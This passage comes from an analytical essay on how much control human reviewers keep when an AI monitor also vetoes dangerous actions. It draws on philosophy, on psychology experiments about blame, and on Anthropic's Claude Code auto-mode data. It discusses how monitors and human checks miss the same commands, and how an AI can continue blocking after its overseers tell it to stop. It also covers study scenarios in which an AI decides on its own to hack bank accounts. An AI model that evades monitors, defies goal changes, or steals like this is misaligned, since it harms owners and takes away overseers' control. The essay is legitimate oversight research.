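Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, applied guidance control to machines. Campaigners and governments were calling for "meaningful human control" of autonomous weapons without a detailed account of what it was. Having a person in the loop is not enough, since that person might just push a button whenever a light goes on. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat the people and the machines as one decision-making mechanism, and adapt Fischer and Ravizza's two requirements to it:

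- *Tracking.* The system responds to the relevant moral reasons of humans and to the relevant facts.
- *Tracing.* The outcome can be traced to at least one person, among those who design or use the system, who understands what it can do and recognises their own responsibility for it.

Tracking comes from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge, in which a person knows something only if they would believe it if it were true and would not believe it if it were false. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of a program that told wolves from huskies by looking for snow in the background. It classified its pictures correctly, but would have called a husky in the snow a wolf. Similarly, a monitor that blocks whatever arrives at night could have a perfect record if all the bad deletions so far happened to arrive then.

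The reasons can be a designer's or a legislator's as well as the operator's, so a monitor can be under meaningful human control while the reviewer is asleep. If the reviewer and the monitor both respond to the right human reasons, and someone is accountable for the monitor, the second veto does not reduce human control.

Enlarging the mechanism also changes the verdict on Frankfurt's own case. Fischer and Ravizza leave out the idle device because it plays no part in how Jones decides. If we count it as part of the system, the system's behavior no longer varies with Jones's reasons, only with Black's. Tracking thus brings back a requirement that things could have gone otherwise, because the system must behave differently when the relevant people have different reasons. A monitor that would block a deletion regardless of anyone's reasons fails this test, even on days when everyone wants the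 deletion blocked.

Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, found a gap in the tracking condition. A system can follow human reasons to a decision only if those reasons favour one option. Often neither option is better, but the two are not equally good either. In Joseph Raz's example, a person is choosing between a career in law and one as a clarinettist. More information would not necessarily settle the choice, and tossing a coin would seem wrong.

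Kozlovski examines three proposals for making tracking work and finds that none solves this problem:

- The system could track only normative reasons, which are good reasons for acting as opposed to whatever actually motivates people. But good reasons are often the ones that leave the choice open.
- Designers could restrict which considerations the system weighs. Those that remain can still conflict.
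- The system could rank reasons by how closely they influence its behaviour. A numerical scale would settle every conflict, but only by inventing a common unit that may not exist.

His example is an officer deciding how to respond to a mutiny over unpaid wages or poor conditions. Software could calculate a "best" response only by assigning exact weights to things like justice, deterrence and reconciliation.

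Suppose the reasons leave 100 of 1,000 proposed deletions open in this way, perhaps because deleting the records would protect privacy but keeping them could help in a legal dispute. A system that keeps the records in all 100 cases tracks human reasons as well as one that deletes them all. Tracking therefore doesn't determine who should settle these cases, though they are arguably where a person's choice matters most. Ruth Chang, whose work Kozlovski discusses, holds that people shape who they are by committing themselves to one option when their reasons don't decide between the options.

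Tracing also becomes harder. A doctor who learns that a system gave an organ to patient A because of A's age still can't explain why age outweighed everything in favour of patient B. Kozlovski adds that people may be reluctant to contest a recommendation when several options are reasonable. Their agreement is then little evidence of control, because they might have agreed with the opposite recommendation. This applies to the experts who mostly followed an AI agent's randomly assigned preference.

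### Control by someone who does nothing

The dual-control car can also have an AI at the wheel and a human in the instructor's seat. The human never touches the controls because the AI drives where the human wants to go. This human is like Black in Frankfurt's story. Frankfurt writes that "Black will have his way" whatever Jones is inclined to do. Jones performs the act, but only Black has power over whether it happens, and he does nothing to produce it. An AI that would have enforced the reviewer's decision is in Black's position.

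The philosopher Philip Pettit calls this kind of standby control virtual control. In *The Virtual Reality of Homo Economicus* (1995), he used the idea to defend economists' assumption that people are self-interested. People usually follow habit or custom without calculating, but they would notice and reconsider if a habit began to harm their interests too much, so self-interest controls their behaviour even when they aren't thinking about it. In his political philosophy, Pettit similarly argues that a kindly master who never interferes with a slave still dominates the slave, because the master could interfere at will.

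Virtual control suits human oversight of AI because one person can watch over far more work than they could do themselves. It also fits the common intuition that a calm supervisor is in charge. But it consists entirely in what would happen if things went differently. Fischer once argued that a person who doesn't act has nothing to guide, so the only control they can have is regulative. (He and Ravizza later withdrew the claim that responsibility for omissions always requires the ability to act.) In a case from *Responsibility, Control, and Omissions*, John sees a child drowning in the sea and decides not to attempt a rescue, but he could not have reached the child in time anyway. He may be responsible for deciding not to try, but apparently not for failing to save the child. Similarly, a driving instructor whose brake pedal is disconnected has no more control over the car than John had over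 the drowning.

A working pedal is not enough either. If the instructor notices nine in ten of the AI's dangerous turns and presses the pedal in time for nine in ten of those, 19% of the dangerous turns still go uncorrected. An instructor who would never press the pedal has a power like the master's but no virtual control in Pettit's sense.

### A human whose answer the machine predicts

Arbital's *Human in counterfactual loop*, by the AI researcher Paul Christiano, describes a system that needs even less of a person's time. Whenever the system needs human feedback, it flips a coin that comes up heads with a very small probability, say 0.001%. It asks a human only if the coin comes up heads, and records the answer, which may arrive long after the decision. Either way, the system predicts what the human would say if asked, and acts on that prediction.

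The occasional questions give the system something definite to predict and supply training data. Since the human has to answer so few questions, they can spend hours on each one. Christiano suggests that the predicted answers could therefore be better than those of a real human who has to decide in seconds.

If the prediction is right, the system does what the person would have approved, and would have done something else if the person's judgement had been different. This clearly meets the tracking condition for human control, but it fails the but-for test because the person makes no choice that affects the action. It fails even when the coin comes up heads, since the system still acts on its prediction. The person's answers can change only later decisions, by improving the predictor. People therefore control the system's general policy for as long as they can retrain it or switch it off.

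If the prediction is wrong, the system does something the person would have refused, and probably nobody notices. Under virtual control, a mistake by the machine prompts the human to intervene, whereas a mistake about what the human would refuse keeps them from intervening.

People can correct only a small share of the errors case by case. In a system that makes a billion decisions a month, they would answer about 10,000 questions. If 1% of the predictions are wrong, the system makes ten million wrong decisions, and about 100 of them turn up among the answers. This is enough to estimate the error rate, but almost all the errors go undiscovered. Christiano claims that with a strong predictor, any failure is either a prediction error or one that real human oversight would also have allowed, but identifying what went wrong in this way doesn't give anyone a chance to stop it.

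### Success, luck and foregone conclusions

Other writers insist on an open outcome. The political theorist Brian Barry, in *Is It Better to Be Powerful or Lucky?* (1980), divided success into two parts:

$$\text{success} = \text{luck} + \text{decisiveness}.$$

Success is the chance of getting what you want, and luck is the chance of getting it without trying. Decisiveness is the difference between the two chances, so someone who would get what they want whether or not they tried is lucky but not powerful.

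Laruelle and Valenciano's version for voting compares a vote with the opposite vote. In the earlier example of 1,000 proposed actions, the human got the outcome they chose in 990 cases, all but the 10 that only the monitor vetoed. By this comparison, they were decisive in 950 of those cases and lucky in the 40 joint vetoes. Barry compares trying with not trying. If not trying means letting everything through, the human was decisive only for the 10 actions that they alone vetoed, and lucky in the other 980 cases.

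Both versions attribute the 40 joint vetoes to luck. The same is true when they are applied to the monitor, so the presence of each check counts as luck for the other. This is reasonable for each check separately, but a company that installed both to stop such actions did not succeed by luck.

Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, define control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals "that are not a foregone conclusion", and to achieve them reliably. Someone who wants the sun to rise tomorrow will get their wish, but they don't control the sunrise. A goal one would reach by doing nothing doesn't count, because control is "an active state". By this definition, if the monitor would have kept the records anyway, the reviewer's refusal is not evidence of control over keeping them.

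But the answer depends on whose monitor it is. Chin and colleagues distinguish the entity that sets a goal from the system it uses to achieve it. If the company installed the monitor to protect its records, the monitor acts as the company's means to that goal, and the company has control whichever check works. If the AI is pursuing its own goal, which happens to match the company's, the company gets what it wants without having control. The company can tell the two cases apart by changing the goal, since Chin and colleagues count the inability to reset goals as a loss of control. If the monitor keeps blocking deletions after the company tells it to stop, the company has lost control of them, and had already lost it while it still wanted them blocked.

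The requirement of activity is harder to reconcile with an instructor who only watches. The best defence is probably that watching is an activity. Chin and colleagues include sensing, deciding and intervening in the loop through which an entity keeps control.

For a reviewer who reads a file and refuses the deletion, when an AI monitor would have blocked it anyway, the views give these answers:

| View | Who has control? |
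|---|---|
| Frankfurt's argument | The reviewer is responsible for refusing, but what happens to the records is not up to them |
| Guidance and regulative control | The reviewer has guidance control over the refusal and no regulative control over the records |
| Tracking and tracing | People do, if the whole system follows the relevant human reasons and someone can answer for it |
| Virtual control | The monitor does, unless a person stands ready to overrule it |
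| Human in the counterfactual loop | Human judgement governs the block only if the monitor acts on a correct prediction of it |
| Success and decisiveness | The reviewer is successful but not decisive, and so lucky |
| Goals that are not a foregone conclusion | Not the reviewer, but the company does if the monitor is its tool and it can change the goal |

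## How people assign responsibility when causes are redundant

Most of the scores and philosophical views discussed so far rest on their authors' judgements about a few small cases, such as two children throwing rocks at a bottle. Psychologists have collected such judgements from many people, but they usually ask how responsible someone was for an outcome, or how far someone caused it, rather than how much control the person had. Their results are therefore only indirect evidence about control.

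### Importance before the event

Lagnado, Gerstenberg and Zultan (2013), in *Causal Responsibility and Counterfactuals*, asked 40 people recruited online to judge contestants in an invented game show. To succeed, a contestant had to click a certain number of times on a dot that moved after every click. In some team challenges one successful player was enough to win, in others every player had to succeed, and the rest mixed the two rules. Participants first rated how critical player A was for the team's outcome in each challenge. They then learned who had succeeded and rated how responsible A was for the win or loss.

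Criticality is how important a person's contribution looks before anyone has acted. A simple rule predicted these ratings almost perfectly, with a correlation of 0.97. A player whose success is necessary is fully critical, and players who can stand in for one another divide the criticality equally. Lagnado and colleagues also give a version for uncertain outcomes, which makes nearly the same predictions:

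$$\text{criticality} = 1 - \frac{P(\text{success} \mid \text{the person fails})}{P(\text{success} \mid \text{the person succeeds})}.$$

Suppose success means stopping a dangerous deletion, which a monitor would veto 90% of the time. If either the monitor's or the reviewer's veto is enough to stop it, the reviewer's criticality is $1 - 0.9/1 = 0.1$. If both vetoes are required, the reviewer's criticality is $1 - 0/0.9 = 1$.

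The second ingredient is how close the person came to being pivotal, which Lagnado and colleagues measure with Chockler and Halpern's $1/(k+1)$. Some of their comparisons hold one ingredient fixed and vary the other.

| Player A's criticality | Changes needed to make A pivotal | Degree of responsibility | Mean rating out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same in these four cases | 2 | 1/3 | 48 |
| | 1 | 1/2 | 58 |
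| | 0 | 1 | 82 |
| | 0 | 1 | 90 |
| Lower | 2 | 1/3 | 31 |
| Higher | 2 | 1/3 | 54 |
| Lower | 1 | 1/2 | 25 |
| Higher | 1 | 1/2 | 66 |

In the first two cases, players who were not pivotal still got about half the maximum rating, though they would get zero under the but-for test. But players who were equally close to pivotal got different ratings when one had looked more important beforehand.

A weighted combination of closeness to pivotality and criticality correlated at 0.90 with the average ratings, compared with 0.77 for closeness alone and 0.67 for criticality alone. Replacing the graded closeness score in the combination with a plain but-for test lowered the correlation only to 0.89, so the overall correlation is weak evidence for the graded score.

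An earlier experiment by the same three researchers supports the grading better. In one challenge, the team needed players C and D to succeed, along with at least one of A and B. When A, C and D fail, it takes three changes to make A pivotal, so A's degree of responsibility is 1/4. When A, B and D fail, it takes one change, so the degree is 1/2. Participants blamed A more in the second case. The but-for test gives A zero in both cases, and dividing the blame equally among the players who failed would give A a third in both.

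One result contradicts both the but-for test and the graded score. When all four players in a team failed, participants held player A more responsible if the team had needed all four to succeed than if it had needed only one. Yet A was already pivotal when one success was enough, whereas three other results would have had to change to make A pivotal when all four were needed. Lagnado and colleagues compare this with bystanders at an attack, who feel less responsible when others could also help. If the pattern extends to oversight, people would hold a reviewer less responsible for missing a dangerous deletion when a monitor could also have stopped it, even though the reviewer's veto would have been enough.

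The ratings also conflict with the Penrose–Banzhaf index, which is the same whether the team needs one success or all of them, but participants saw a large difference in criticality between the two rules. Gerstenberg, Lagnado and Zultan (2023) found in *Making a positive difference* that people consider a player's chances of being pivotal for a success and disregard failures. This pattern is closer to Coleman's approach, which treats the power to initiate and the power to prevent separately.

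### Credit in lopsided votes

Committees allow a finer test, because after a unanimous vote, several other votes may have to change before any one member's vote becomes pivotal. In *Responsibility judgments in voting scenarios*, Gerstenberg, Halpern and Tenenbaum (2015) varied the size of a committee (three or five members), the members' parties, the party backing the policy, the number of votes the policy needed and how each member voted. This produced 170 situations. Each of 208 participants saw 17 of them and rated the responsibility of one or two members whose vote matched the outcome.

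Responsibility rose as voters came closer to being pivotal, but much less steeply than $1/(k+1)$. Suppose a policy needs one vote and all five committee members support it. Under that formula, each member's degree of responsibility is 1/5, compared with 1 for a sole supporter. In the researchers' fullest statistical model, this difference accounts for only about 12 points out of 100. How far a member agreed with the rest of the committee accounts for another 22 points, because participants gave more responsibility to people who voted against the majority.

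If all five members belong to the party backing the policy, the model predicts a rating of about 45 for each. The ratings add up to about 225, so they can't be shares of a fixed total. A sole supporter from that party, facing four opponents from the other party, would get about 80.

Party membership also affected judgments of responsibility. When a policy failed, participants held members of the party backing it more responsible for voting no than members of the other party. When a policy passed, judgments did not differ reliably between the parties. Gerstenberg and colleagues expected this pattern. A "no" from a member of the backing party is more surprising and, in their model, more critical, whereas surprise and criticality have opposite effects on responsibility when the policy passes.

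But criticality had no detectable effect in a model that combined it only with closeness to pivotality. It became a significant predictor only in the fullest model, which also included how surprising the vote was and whether the policy passed. This is a problem for applying the game-show formula to committees of reviewers. Perhaps a rejected policy is not a failure in the way a lost game is.

If surprise also affects how people judge reviewers, a reviewer who rarely refuses would get unusually high credit for a refusal. A reviewer who refuses every dangerous request alongside an equally careful monitor would get less credit for each refusal, partly because their refusals are predictable.

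### A human driver and a machine driver

Participants in these experiments judged people. *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (Awad, Levine and colleagues, 2020) described crashes in which a car killed a pedestrian. A primary driver drove the car, and a secondary driver watched and could override the first. The researchers varied whether each driver was a human or a machine.

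They also varied the type of mistake. In a "bad intervention", the primary driver was on a safe course and the secondary driver steered the car into the pedestrian. In a "missed intervention", the primary driver was heading for the pedestrian and the secondary driver did nothing. Using 100-point scales, participants rated how blameworthy each driver was and how much each had caused the death.

When an intervention was bad, scores depended on which driver made the mistake, but not reliably on the kind of driver. In the first study, with 786 participants, the driver who wrongly took over scored about 64 points higher than the one who had been on course.

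A missed intervention has the same structure as two checks that both let a dangerous action through, so each driver has a degree of responsibility of 1. But participants rated the human about 17 points higher than the machine. A machine that was the primary driver scored 57 when a human was watching and 68 when another machine was watching. The number of drivers and their behaviour were the same in both cases, so redundancy can't explain the difference.

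The size of this effect is much less certain than its direction. In two later studies that presented missed interventions as news stories, the human scored about 11 points higher than the machine among 375 online workers, but only 2.6 points higher in a representative sample of 2,000 Americans. Awad and colleagues warn that juries may be too lenient towards carmakers when both drivers fail. The 2.6-point gap only weakly supports this warning, though it was statistically significant and most demographic groups differed in the same direction.

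### Choosing who drives

*Towards a computational model of responsibility judgments in sequential human-AI collaboration* (Tsirtsis, Gomez-Rodriguez and Gerstenberg, 2024) studied a person and an AI who take turns driving to work. The person knows about road closures, and the AI knows which roads are congested. At some point the AI asks who should drive the rest of the way, and the person decides. Fifty participants watched 16 journeys in which the pair failed to arrive on time, and rated how responsible the person and the AI were.

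The 16 journeys formed eight pairs. Both journeys in a pair showed the same route and the same decisions, but the car would have arrived on time in only one of them if the person had made the other choice. In the other journey, the car would still have been late, just as the applicant would be rejected whichever of the two AI models the recruiter chose.

This directly tests whether but-for dependence affects judgments of responsibility, and the effect was small. Participants held the person 6.5 points more responsible when the other choice would have succeeded, but the 95% interval ran from −0.75 to 13.78, so the true effect could be zero. They also held the person more responsible for choices that looked wrong given what the person knew at the time.

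Tsirtsis and colleagues built a model of the person's responsibility from two things: how likely the other choice would have been to succeed, and how much one would have expected the person to make it. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.83 with the average ratings, against 0.38 for a model based only on how long the person drove. For the AI, driving time did better. It had a correlation of 0.96 with the ratings, while a model based mainly on whether the car would have arrived without the AI's help managed 0.64. (The AI's ratings varied little between journeys, so there was less to explain.)

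Participants also differed in ways the averages don't show. Driving time best predicted how much responsibility 21 of the 50 participants assigned to the person, while the full model was the best predictor for only three. Many people seem to judge responsibility by how much someone did, which is closer to what Anthropic's 26% figure measures than to the but-for test.

### Misuse, misalignment and a bank theft

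In the crash stories, the human and the machine shared a task. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) instead used a chain in which one agent gives an instruction and the other steals money by hacking bank accounts. In the misuse version, a user orders the hacking. In some misalignment versions, the user asks only for money and the AI decides to hack, while in others the AI also chooses the goal. The researchers also swapped the roles of the human and the AI. The first study had 50 participants and the other four had about 160 each.

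| What happens | Human's causal rating | AI's causal rating |
|---|---|---|
| Human orders the hacking, AI does it | 82 | 62 |
| Human asks for money, AI decides to hack | 51 | 80 |
| AI chooses both the goal and the hacking | 48 | 78 |
| AI orders the hacking, human does it | 84 | 56 |
| AI asks for money, human decides to hack | 93 | 27 |

Participants usually gave the higher rating to whoever decided on the hacking. But when one agent ordered it and the other carried it out, they gave the higher rating to the human, whichever role the human had. Carro and Lagnado suggest that people see an AI carrying out orders as having little autonomy.

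Participants also estimated how likely the theft would have been without each agent. In the misuse case, their estimates were 24 out of 100 without the human and 22 without the AI. So participants thought the two were about equally necessary, but they rated the human 20 points higher as a cause and 39 points higher for blame.

The last study suggests that the human share depends partly on how the AI is described. Carro and Lagnado described the AI as two components, a language model that planned the theft and a tool that carried it out. When the user had only asked for money, the user's causal rating fell from 51 to 25, and the two components scored 69 and 78. If we divide the human's rating by the total, the human share falls from 39% to 15%. The ratings came from different groups of participants, and the new story gave more detail about how the AI worked, but the user did the same thing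 in both stories. A company could apparently make its staff look less responsible for an AI's actions by describing the software in more detail.

### How the ratings compare with the formal scores

Within a fixed team rule, the ratings resemble Lagnado and colleagues' version of Chockler and Halpern's score, because people give some responsibility to agents who weren't pivotal, and more to those who were closer to being pivotal. Adding criticality makes the combined formula look more like Beckers's degree of responsibility. Both formulas add two terms, one for what the agent could expect to change and one for the agent's role in what happened. For a reviewer whose veto is sufficient, criticality is $1 - p$, where $p$ is the chance that the monitor vetoes too. Beckers's first term has the same value if the reviewer knows $p$.

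None of the formal scores accounts for the other patterns. They don't raise an agent's responsibility because its vote was surprising, or lower it because the agent is a machine. Braham and van Hees's measure assigns each agent less responsibility when more agents contribute, which fits the drop in the user's rating when the AI was split into two components, but it would not have given the two components nearly the same ratings as the undivided AI.

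Testing the standby backup requires a different kind of experiment, because every agent in these studies had a part in events. *If not me, then who?* (Wu and Gerstenberg, 2024) offers a model that could cover this case. It simulates what would have happened if someone else had taken a person's place, and predicts more responsibility for people who are harder to replace. On this model, a driver who brakes would be less responsible for stopping the car if a reliable automatic system was ready to brake instead. *Responsibility for influencing others* (Hu, Gerstenberg and Wu, 2026) reports that people assign more responsibility to those who can influence others. A monitor that shows its verdict to the reviewer first might therefore get more credit than one that works separately, even if both give the same verdicts.

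### Are these judgements evidence about control?

People's judgements about causation deserve to be taken seriously because theories of causation already depend on intuitions. Philosophers reject a definition when it contradicts their intuitions about Suzy and Billy, so it seems arbitrary to ignore hundreds of people's judgements about 170 committees. Lagnado and colleagues discuss the complaint that existing definitions rely on intuitions about very few of the possible causal structures, a problem that larger experiments can help to correct. Carro and Lagnado point out that legal decisions about causation often draw on the same common sense. When a company says that people control its AI, it presumably wants the public to understand "control" in the ordinary sense. If a measure gives a reviewer zero for a joint veto, its defenders should at least explain why they depart from ordinary judgement.

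One objection to responsibility ratings is that they measure several things at once. Lagnado and Gerstenberg, in *A Difference-Making Framework for Intuitive Judgments of Responsibility*, describe a Kentucky city council candidate who tied with his opponent at 669 votes each. His wife hadn't voted because he had told her not to bother. Her vote would have won him the seat, but he didn't blame her. "Responsible" can refer to her effect on the result, her duty to vote or the blame she deserves, and a single rating doesn't show which the participant meant.

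Blame may even change how people see the causes. *Predicting responsibility judgments from dispositional inferences and causal attributions* (Langenhoff, Wiegmann and colleagues, 2021) discusses the psychologist Mark Alicke's theory that strong negative emotions create a desire to blame, which can bias people's view of what happened. An earlier version of the paper, *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* (2018), reports that ratings of blame and causal responsibility did not differ significantly in the car studies, so the researchers pooled them. This suggests that participants may not have kept the two questions apart.

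People can partly separate these judgements, though. In the bank theft, the AI that followed orders scored 62 as a cause but only 47 for blame. In further experiments on voting, Langenhoff and colleagues found that a vote's importance matters more for judgements of responsibility and its surprisingness more for judgements of wrongfulness. Careful wording can therefore reduce this mixing but probably not eliminate it.

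Beliefs about machine minds are harder to remove. Awad and colleagues say it is unclear what people mean when they blame a car. They might want to punish the company, or they might blame the car as they would blame a forest fire for driving people from their homes. Participants rated the human and machine drivers as equally competent, so the lower blame for machines doesn't seem to reflect a belief that the machine was less able to prevent the crash.

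Some comparisons are much better evidence about control than others. The rise from 48 to 82 in the game show came from comparing players under the same team rule, so beliefs about machines can't explain it. Comparing a human and an AI that each hack a bank on someone else's orders is far less useful, because participants gave the human 84 and the AI 62 for the same act. Using those numbers to calculate a human share would credit people with more control simply for being human.

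## What extra vetoes add: an experiment scored by each measure

Anthropic's announcement *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports an experiment in which people and a machine judged the same dangerous commands, with enough detail to calculate a human share under each measure. Claude Code is a coding agent that writes software and runs commands on the user's computer. In manual mode, it asks for permission before running commands. In auto mode, a classifier, which is a separate AI check, decides which commands may run.

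### One planted command per session

A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. They worked in a test environment and knew that someone was evaluating them, but not which behaviour mattered. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. (Approving it never ran anything dangerous.)

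The testers blocked 143 of these commands, or 13.6%. The classifier blocked 937 of the same 1,053, or 89%. The classifier alone blocked 800, and the testers alone blocked 6. Testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Fatigue is the obvious explanation for the testers' decline, although those who got through 50 prompts may also have been the ones who clicked fastest.

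In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans it presents. So users do refuse things, at least when they can see what they are deciding, though many presumably reject a plan because they want a different one, not because it is dangerous. Late in a session, the testers refused a dangerous command hardly more often than ordinary users refuse any command (3%).

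Anthropic was testing its own product, and published the results while making it the default. The choice of commands also affects the classifier's score. In Anthropic's earlier engineering post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the classifier missed 17% of 52 risky actions from employees' real sessions, compared with 11% here. The testers had no projects of their own to lose, which may have made them careless, though knowing they were being evaluated may have made them more careful. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

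Data from real use support the same conclusion. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. These data are harder to interpret because users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

The main limitation for measuring the human share is that Anthropic compared the two checks but did not run them in series, so no tester had the classifier as a backup. The calculations below assume that the testers and the classifier would each have made the same decisions together as they did separately.

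### From 0.6% to 50%

The published figures are enough to fill in the whole table. The testers blocked 143 commands, including 6 that the other check did not block, so both checks blocked the other 137. That leaves 110 that neither blocked.

| | Classifier blocks | Classifier allows | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocks | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approves | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

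Suppose that either check can veto a command. Then 943 commands stop. Let $h = 6$ be the number that only the testers block, $m = 800$ the number that only the classifier blocks, and $b = 137$ the number that both block. Three ways of crediting the joint blocks give three human shares:

$$\frac{h}{h+m+b} = 0.6\%, \qquad \frac{h + b/2}{h+m+b} = 7.9\%, \qquad \frac{h+b}{h+m+b} = 15.2\%.$$

The first measure is the but-for test, which gives nobody credit for a joint block. The second divides credit for each joint block equally, as the Shapley value does. When there are two vetoes, Chockler and Halpern's degree of responsibility and Braham and van Hees's measure also divide it equally. The third counts every veto that was enough by itself, as the NESS test does.

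| Way of counting | Testers' credit for stops | Classifier's credit for stops |
|---|---|---|
| But-for test | 6 (0.6%) | 800 (84.8%) |
| Equal split of joint blocks | 74.5 (7.9%) | 868.5 (92.1%) |
| Every sufficient veto | 143 (15.2%) | 937 (99.4%) |
| In sequence, classifier first | 6 (0.6%) | 937 (99.4%) |
| In sequence, tester first | 143 (15.2%) | 800 (84.8%) |
| Voting index based only on the rule | 50% | 50% |

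The two sequences stop the same 943 commands. If the classifier goes first, it stops 937, and the testers see only the 116 it missed and stop 6 of them. If the testers go first, they stop 143 and leave 800 for the classifier to stop. A company that counts refusals in its log could therefore multiply its human share by about 24 by putting the testers first, without making anyone safer.

A voting index gives the testers 50% however they behave, because each check has a veto. Their share under the other measures would fall during a session. If the classifier duplicated the same proportion of human blocks throughout, counting every veto would give the testers about 19% of the stops early on and under 6% after 50 prompts.

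The 0.6% is based on only six commands. Another run of the same experiment could easily produce three or ten, but even ten would be about 1%.

Both checks were pivotal for each of the 110 commands that got through, so the but-for test and the degree of responsibility give both the maximum score for every one. Across all 1,053 commands, the testers were pivotal 116 times, the same as the number of commands the classifier missed. The testers' 110 failures make up almost all of that score.

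Without the classifier, there would have been only 143 stops, and the testers would have been responsible for all of them. Adding the classifier raises the number of stops to 943 and cuts the human share from 100% to between 0.6% and 15.2% on the measures that use actual vetoes, even though the testers still block the same commands. If the company instead starts with the classifier and adds the testers, it gains 6 stops but has to ask a person about every command.

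Auto mode as Anthropic sells it instead removes the routine human veto, which on these figures would lose the 6 stops. After a block, the agent usually looks for a safer route or asks the user, and manual approval returns only after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. None of the 110 commands that neither check caught would restore manual approval, because a missed command doesn't count as a block.

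### The checks tend to miss the same commands

If the two checks had failed independently, the testers would have caught the classifier's misses at the same rate as everything else. The expected number is

$$116 \times \frac{143}{1{,}053} \approx 16.$$

They caught 6, or 5.2%. They caught 14.6% of the commands that the classifier did block. A gap this wide would arise by chance less than 1% of the time if the 1,053 trials were independent. Anthropic does not say how many distinct commands it used, so the trials may not have been independent. If a few commands account for most of the classifier's misses, the evidence for a general pattern is weaker.

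Let $q_H$ and $q_M$ be the proportions that the human and the machine miss, and $\rho$ the correlation between their misses. The proportion that gets past both is

$$q_H q_M + \rho \sqrt{q_H(1-q_H)\,q_M(1-q_M)}.$$

Here $\rho$ is only about 0.09. With no correlation, adding the testers would have reduced the miss rate from the classifier's 11.0% to 9.5%, but it falls only to 10.4%. Even this small correlation removes about 10 of the 16 stops that the testers would otherwise have added, because the testers catch so few commands.

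One likely reason is that some commands hide their danger from any reader. But there is reason to expect a real user to do better than these testers on the classifier's misses. Anthropic found that in most of the misses it examined from the earlier test, the classifier had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, a user might ask the agent to "clean up" a proposed code change, and the agent might overwrite the project's shared history. The user knows whether they meant that, but a tester working on someone else's code doesn't, so the experiment may understate what people can add.

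The classifier is designed to receive the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so that the agent can't persuade it to approve something. A person who reads those explanations can still be persuaded. Giving reviewers different information should make a second check more useful, because two reviewers who read the same summary are likely to make the same mistake.

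### Does a backup make people check less?

So far we have assumed that the testers block the same 143 commands whether or not a classifier backs them up. Research on social loafing gives reason to doubt this. People put less effort into a task when they share it than when they do it alone, especially if nobody can identify their contribution.

In *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation*, Cymek, Jahn and Manzey (2016) tested this with 36 people in a simulated control room of a chemical plant. While doing two other tasks, participants monitored an automated process and could check each of its 144 diagnoses against the raw data. Some worked alone. Others believed that a partner was monitoring the same process and that only the team's result would count.

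People working alone fully checked 112 diagnoses on average, and people with a partner checked 85. Together, the pairs covered 125, counting every diagnosis that at least one partner had fully checked, which was not significantly more than one person alone. Two independent people who each checked as diligently as the solo workers would have covered about 137. Loafing therefore removed roughly half of the expected gain, and the experiment was too small to confirm the rest. Because the automation made no errors, the study measured effort rather than missed failures.

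In *Redundant Automation Monitoring*, Cymek (2018) added failures for participants to find and varied the feedback they expected. Across two experiments, participants who worked with a partner and expected feedback only on the team made fewer checks and found 25% fewer automation failures than those working alone. The pairs' combined results were no better than one person's. Partnered participants who expected individual feedback performed about as well as people working alone, and adding a second person improved the combined result.

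Each of these pairs consisted of two people with similar abilities, but in Anthropic's experiment the backup is far better than the person. If the testers also caught 25% fewer dangerous commands because of the classifier, they would block about 107, and the two checks together would still stop about 941. Even if the testers stopped reading altogether, the classifier alone would stop 937.

Loafing can only make a combined system worse than the person alone if the person was better than the backup. Suppose a person catches a proportion $h$ alone and $h'$ with a backup, and the backup independently catches $m$. The combination catches at least as much as the person alone when

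$$1-(1-h')(1-m) \ge h, \qquad \text{or} \qquad h' \ge \frac{h-m}{1-m}.$$

If a reviewer who catches 90% alone gets a backup that catches 50%, the reviewer must still catch at least 80% for the two together to match the original 90%. If the reviewer slips to 75%, the two together catch less than the reviewer used to catch alone. With the figures from Anthropic's experiment, the threshold is below zero, so the combination could not do worse than the testers alone, however little effort they made once they had the classifier. Their reduced effort would still matter if the classifier were switched off and they had lost the habit of checking.

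#### Searching without seeing

A machine partner can have a similar effect, and the usual measures of effort may not reveal it. In *Lean back or lean in?*, Cymek and colleagues (2023) asked people to find defects in 320 images of circuit boards. Of the 42 participants they analysed, half worked alone as a control group and half double-checked boards that a robot arm had marked after only pretending to inspect them. The images were blurred until participants moved a small window across them, so the researchers could record how much of each board people looked at and for how long.

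The robot marked every defect in the first three quarters of the experiment and then missed five. People working with it found 3.3 of those five on average, and people working alone found 4.2. Yet the two groups spent about the same time and looked at about the same area, and both said they had tried hard. The researchers suggest that people working with the robot looked without fully taking in what they saw.

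If this is right, a log showing that a reviewer opened every file and spent eleven seconds on each is poor evidence of attention. The result needs replication, though. The reported p-value of 0.029 appears to come from a one-sided test, and a two-sided test would probably put it above the usual threshold of 0.05. The rarity of unmarked defects could also explain the result. People working with the robot had seen 240 images without a single unmarked defect, while those working alone had been finding defects throughout. People are known to miss targets they rarely encounter, whether or not they have a partner to rely on.

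A human reviewer placed after a good classifier is in the same position, since the classifier has already removed almost every dangerous command. The robot team still did better overall. In the last quarter, the robot correctly marked 19 of the 24 defects and the people found 3.3 more, for a total of about 22, compared with about 19 for someone working alone.

#### Whether to show the first verdict

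In *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*, Cymek (2024) examined whether it matters if the second person sees the first person's findings. Participants searched mammogram-like images for a letter E hidden among visual noise and letter Fs. Every 80 images contained nine targets.

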